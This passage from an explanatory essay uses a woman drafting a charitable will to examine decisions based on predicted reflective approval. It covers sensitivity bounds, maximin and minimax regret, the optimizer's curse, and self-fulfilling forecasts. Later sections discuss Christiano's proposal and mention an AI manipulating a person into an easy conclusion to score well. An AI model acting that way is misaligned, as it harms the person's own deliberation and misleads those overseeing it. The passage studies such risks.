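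This tipping point doesn't measure how strong the hidden trait is. The 2019 paper *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies* describes the analysis as a statement about the hypothetical bias needed to change a study's conclusions. Someone still has to judge whether generosity could plausibly shift the odds by a factor of 1.6. Frazier and colleagues add that a single $\Gamma$ can understate the problem in a study with several outcomes, because hidden traits may affect each outcome differently. A study that recorded people's yearly donations as well as their wills might need more than one parameter.

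### Two decisions with the same range

Suppose Ana is considering two ways of committing half her estate to charity. She could put it in a trust that she can never undo, which is worth +1 if she would approve after the year and −2 if she would not. Or she could write the gift into a will that she can change later, which is worth +1 if she would approve and −0.3 if she would not. The −0.3 accounts for the solicitor's fee and the risk that she dies before changing the will. Doing neither is worth 0.

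If an act gains $g$ when she would approve and loses $l$ when she would not, its expected value is positive when her chance of approving is above

$$
\frac{l}{g + l}.
$$

| Act | Chance needed | Value if her chance is 0.35 | Value if her chance is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent trust | 0.67 | −0.95 | +0.40 |
| Changeable will | 0.23 | +0.16 | +0.74 |

The whole range is above 0.23, so the changeable will is worthwhile at every value in it. The range includes values on both sides of 0.67, so it does not justify the trust. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes the general problem that when the possible effects include both gains and losses, the data cannot determine whether acting is better. In the sensitivity analysis, the will remains worthwhile until $k$ reaches about 2.7, but the case for the trust fails once $k$ passes 0.2, a value that allows hardly any changes of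 mind after the first month.

If the trust were the only alternative to doing nothing, someone who saw only the figure of 0.70 would choose it, because its expected value at that figure is +0.10. Manski discusses two rules for people who don't find any single probability credible. Someone using *maximin* compares the worst outcomes, −0.95 for the trust and 0 for declining it, and so declines. Someone using *minimax regret* compares how far each choice could fall short of the best one. Choosing the trust could leave Ana 0.95 worse off than declining it, while declining could leave her 0.40 worse off than choosing it, so someone using this rule would also decline.

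The rules can lead to different choices. If the range were 0.50 to 0.95, maximin would still mean declining the trust, because accepting it could lose 0.50. Minimax regret would mean accepting it, because declining could miss a larger gain of 0.85. Manski claims only that such rules are reasonable, since nobody can show which choice is optimal without knowing more.

Ana might also commit part of the money. If the gains and losses are proportional to the amount, the minimax-regret choice is to put $0.40/(0.40 + 0.95)$, or about 30 per cent, of the planned gift in the trust. Her largest possible regret then falls from 0.40 to 0.28, by a formula in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022). But a smaller gift is a different proposal, and she might feel differently about it.

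The range assumes that Ana resembles the people in the study. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes how to relax this kind of assumption by limiting the ratio between the outcome rates of people whose outcomes researchers observed and people whose outcomes they did not. If Ana's chance of saying yes after a month is within a factor of 1.15 of the 0.70 for similar participants, her range for the year widens to between 0.30 and 0.87, which doesn't change either decision.

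A more serious problem is that the figure of −0.3 applies only if Ana discovers and corrects a mistake. She isn't going to have the year of reflection that would reveal it, so she may never revisit the will. If an uncorrected mistake costs 2 and she has only a 50 per cent chance of correcting it, the average loss is 1.15. The will then needs a 0.53 chance of approval, and only part of the range is that high. The whole range is high enough only if she has at least an 86 per cent chance of correcting a mistake. It would therefore make sense for her to book a review with the solicitor when she signs.

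### Searching for the most approved option

So far, the predictor has assessed proposals that somebody else chose. Now suppose an assistant drafts several versions of the will and keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. Ana has a true 0.5 chance of approving each of three drafts, and each forecast is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The forecast for any one draft averages 0.5. The highest of the three is 0.7 unless all of them are too low, which happens one time in eight, so it averages

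$$
\tfrac{7}{8} \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.3 = 0.65.
$$

Seven times out of eight, the winning draft appears to pass the 0.67 threshold for a permanent trust. Its real expected value is −0.50.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its illustration, quoted on the page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

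Ordinary validation can miss errors that matter when the predictor is used to choose the draft with the highest forecast. Suppose a predictor is accurate on 990 of 1,000 possible drafts and gives each of those at most a 0.8 chance of approval. The other ten use unusually emotional language, and it gives each of them a 0.95 chance when the true chance is 0.30. Its average forecast is too high by less than one percentage point, and a random test of 100 drafts would include about one of the ten. But choosing the highest forecast among all 1,000 drafts would always select one of them.

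Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In a simple version, researchers pull each forecast towards the average for all drafts, and pull it further when the errors are large compared with the real differences. If the true chances average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a forecast of 0.7 becomes

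$$
0.5 + \frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.54.
$$

This works if researchers know roughly how large the errors are. It would do little about the ten emotional drafts, whose errors are much larger than usual. To find those drafts, researchers need to run the search first, have people reflect on its winning drafts, and compare their verdicts with the forecasts.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that an overestimate does no harm to someone who only needs to find the best option, as long as that option has the highest estimate. Ana needs an accurate forecast as well as the right ranking, because she has to compare the forecast with a threshold.

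### Telling Ana the prediction

Ana can hardly use the forecast without seeing it, but seeing it may change what she later concludes. She might even stop thinking about the question because it seems settled. The forecast of 0.70 is about an imagined year in which she never sees a forecast, so showing it to her doesn't make it wrong about that year, but her later answer can't be used to score it fairly.

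Bengio and colleagues deal with this by separating the trained predictor, $Q$, from the predictions that a system releases, $\widetilde{Q}$. The expression $\mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = q)$ means that someone sets the released number to $q$, whatever the predictor had calculated. This can change the predictor's forecasts about the future but not its estimates about the past. A stranger could infer something about Ana's earlier life from learning that a good forecaster had given her 0.9, but not from learning that someone had simply decided to tell her 0.9.

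If $y$ is the statement that Ana says yes and $x$ is what the predictor knows about her, a released number remains accurate after its own effects when

$$
q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).
$$

How many numbers satisfy this depends on how Ana would react:

| Ana's chance of yes after hearing $q$ | Numbers that remain accurate |
|---|---|
| $0.3 + 0.5q$ | 0.6 |
| 0.9 if $q$ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
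| 0.3 if $q$ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0.7 | None |

In the last case, the design allows the system to release the number with the smallest error (0.5, which is off by 0.2) or to withhold a prediction. When several numbers would remain accurate, the *scaffold*, the code around the predictor, chooses between them and must use explicit criteria that people can audit. In the second row, choosing between 0.2 and 0.9 largely means choosing Ana's answer for her, and either number would look well calibrated afterwards. Bengio and colleagues mention choosing the safer number in such cases, but it is unclear which number would be safer for a question about a will.

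Their design also bars the training process from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its released forecasts. Developers may add later observations to a future predictor's training data. For reflective verdicts, those records should state whether the person had seen a forecast. Otherwise, the next predictor could learn from people who had followed the previous one's forecast.

Researchers can measure how seeing a forecast affects people's answers by showing forecasts to a random half of participants. Suppose the forecasts average 0.7, and 70 per cent of the people who don't see them say yes, but 78 per cent of those who do see them say yes. Showing the forecasts has then raised the share who say yes by 8 percentage points. The effect may be smaller if the solicitor first goes through the reasons that changed other people's minds and asks for Ana's own answer before showing her the forecast.

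### Whether to rely on predicted verdicts at all

Christiano once defined values through an imagined process of reflection, but he came to prefer relying on what people actually conclude. In his later proposal, an AI keeps people safe and preserves their options while they deliberate however they want, then follows their conclusions. He wanted to avoid even a modest counterfactual, such as what people would have said if they had stayed safe, because he expected it to bring back many of the earlier proposal's problems. An AI following this approach would help Ana keep her will changeable and would protect her from pressure, without trying to act on her answer before she gives it.

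If the AI's goal were only to satisfy whatever Ana concluded, it could do well by manipulating her into an easy conclusion. Christiano tentatively proposes that she regularly look at the person she has become and judge how much of what she values has been lost in the change. The AI's final score is multiplied by the share that survived each time. If she loses 0.1 per cent a week for a year, the AI keeps $0.999^{52}$, or about 95 per cent, of its score. If it manipulates her in one week so that she judges 99 per cent to be lost, it keeps about 1 per cent, however pleased she is at the end. Christiano thought this formula had many problems but considered the general direction promising.

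Christiano also argued that an aligned AI need not share people's preferences-on-reflection, as long as it is competent and helps them stay in control while they reflect in their own way. On this view, Ana's assistant needs to notice if someone is tampering with her thinking, but it doesn't need to know whether she would say yes in a year. Christiano expected noticing tampering to be easier than predicting her answer. He compared this with trusting his own future reasoning, even though he will use textbooks that other people wrote.

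A critic replied that being unable to work out what people would want on reflection looks like incompetence, and that an AI with this weakness may well have others. The critic added that a textbook can contain subtle mistakes, which matter more if other powerful AI systems could exploit them. Christiano accepted that his proposal works only if the people checking for tampering can understand whatever the AI understands about the situation. If Ana lost 1 per cent of what she values each week without noticing, she would lose about 41 per cent in a year, and none of the loss would count against the AI.

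Sometimes it is also impossible to wait for a person's real conclusions. Doctors have to continue or stop treating S, the young woman with the brain injury, and either choice may go against what she would have wanted. If Ana dies in March, her will takes effect as it stands. People already act on guesses in such cases, and a forecast with a scored track record and a range that reflects its uncertainty could be better than an unexamined guess.

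Protecting deliberation also requires a judgment about which influences to allow. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system that structures how people interact makes some actions easier and others harder, so it is never neutral. They also note that societies shape some preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and efforts to reduce smoking. An assistant that blocked everything that might change Ana's mind would have to keep her away from her children. One of Kanwal and Tran's criteria for acceptable influence is that people endorse the resulting changes on reflection. If Ana hasn't yet reflected, applying this criterion means predicting what she would endorse, which is the kind of counterfactual Christiano hoped to avoid.

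Christiano proposes relying on narrower preferences about the near future, which an AI can learn without knowing what Ana will finally conclude. This makes validation easier because Ana can say this week whether she minds her son raising the subject of the will, and researchers can score a predictor on many such answers. But she may not object to an influence she would regret after more thought, so some of the original problem remains.

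For Ana, both approaches favour a will she can change and a date to review it. They differ more over S. She can no longer deliberate, so there is no deliberation to protect, and the people deciding for her must either predict what she would have wanted or use another standard, such as what would be best for her.
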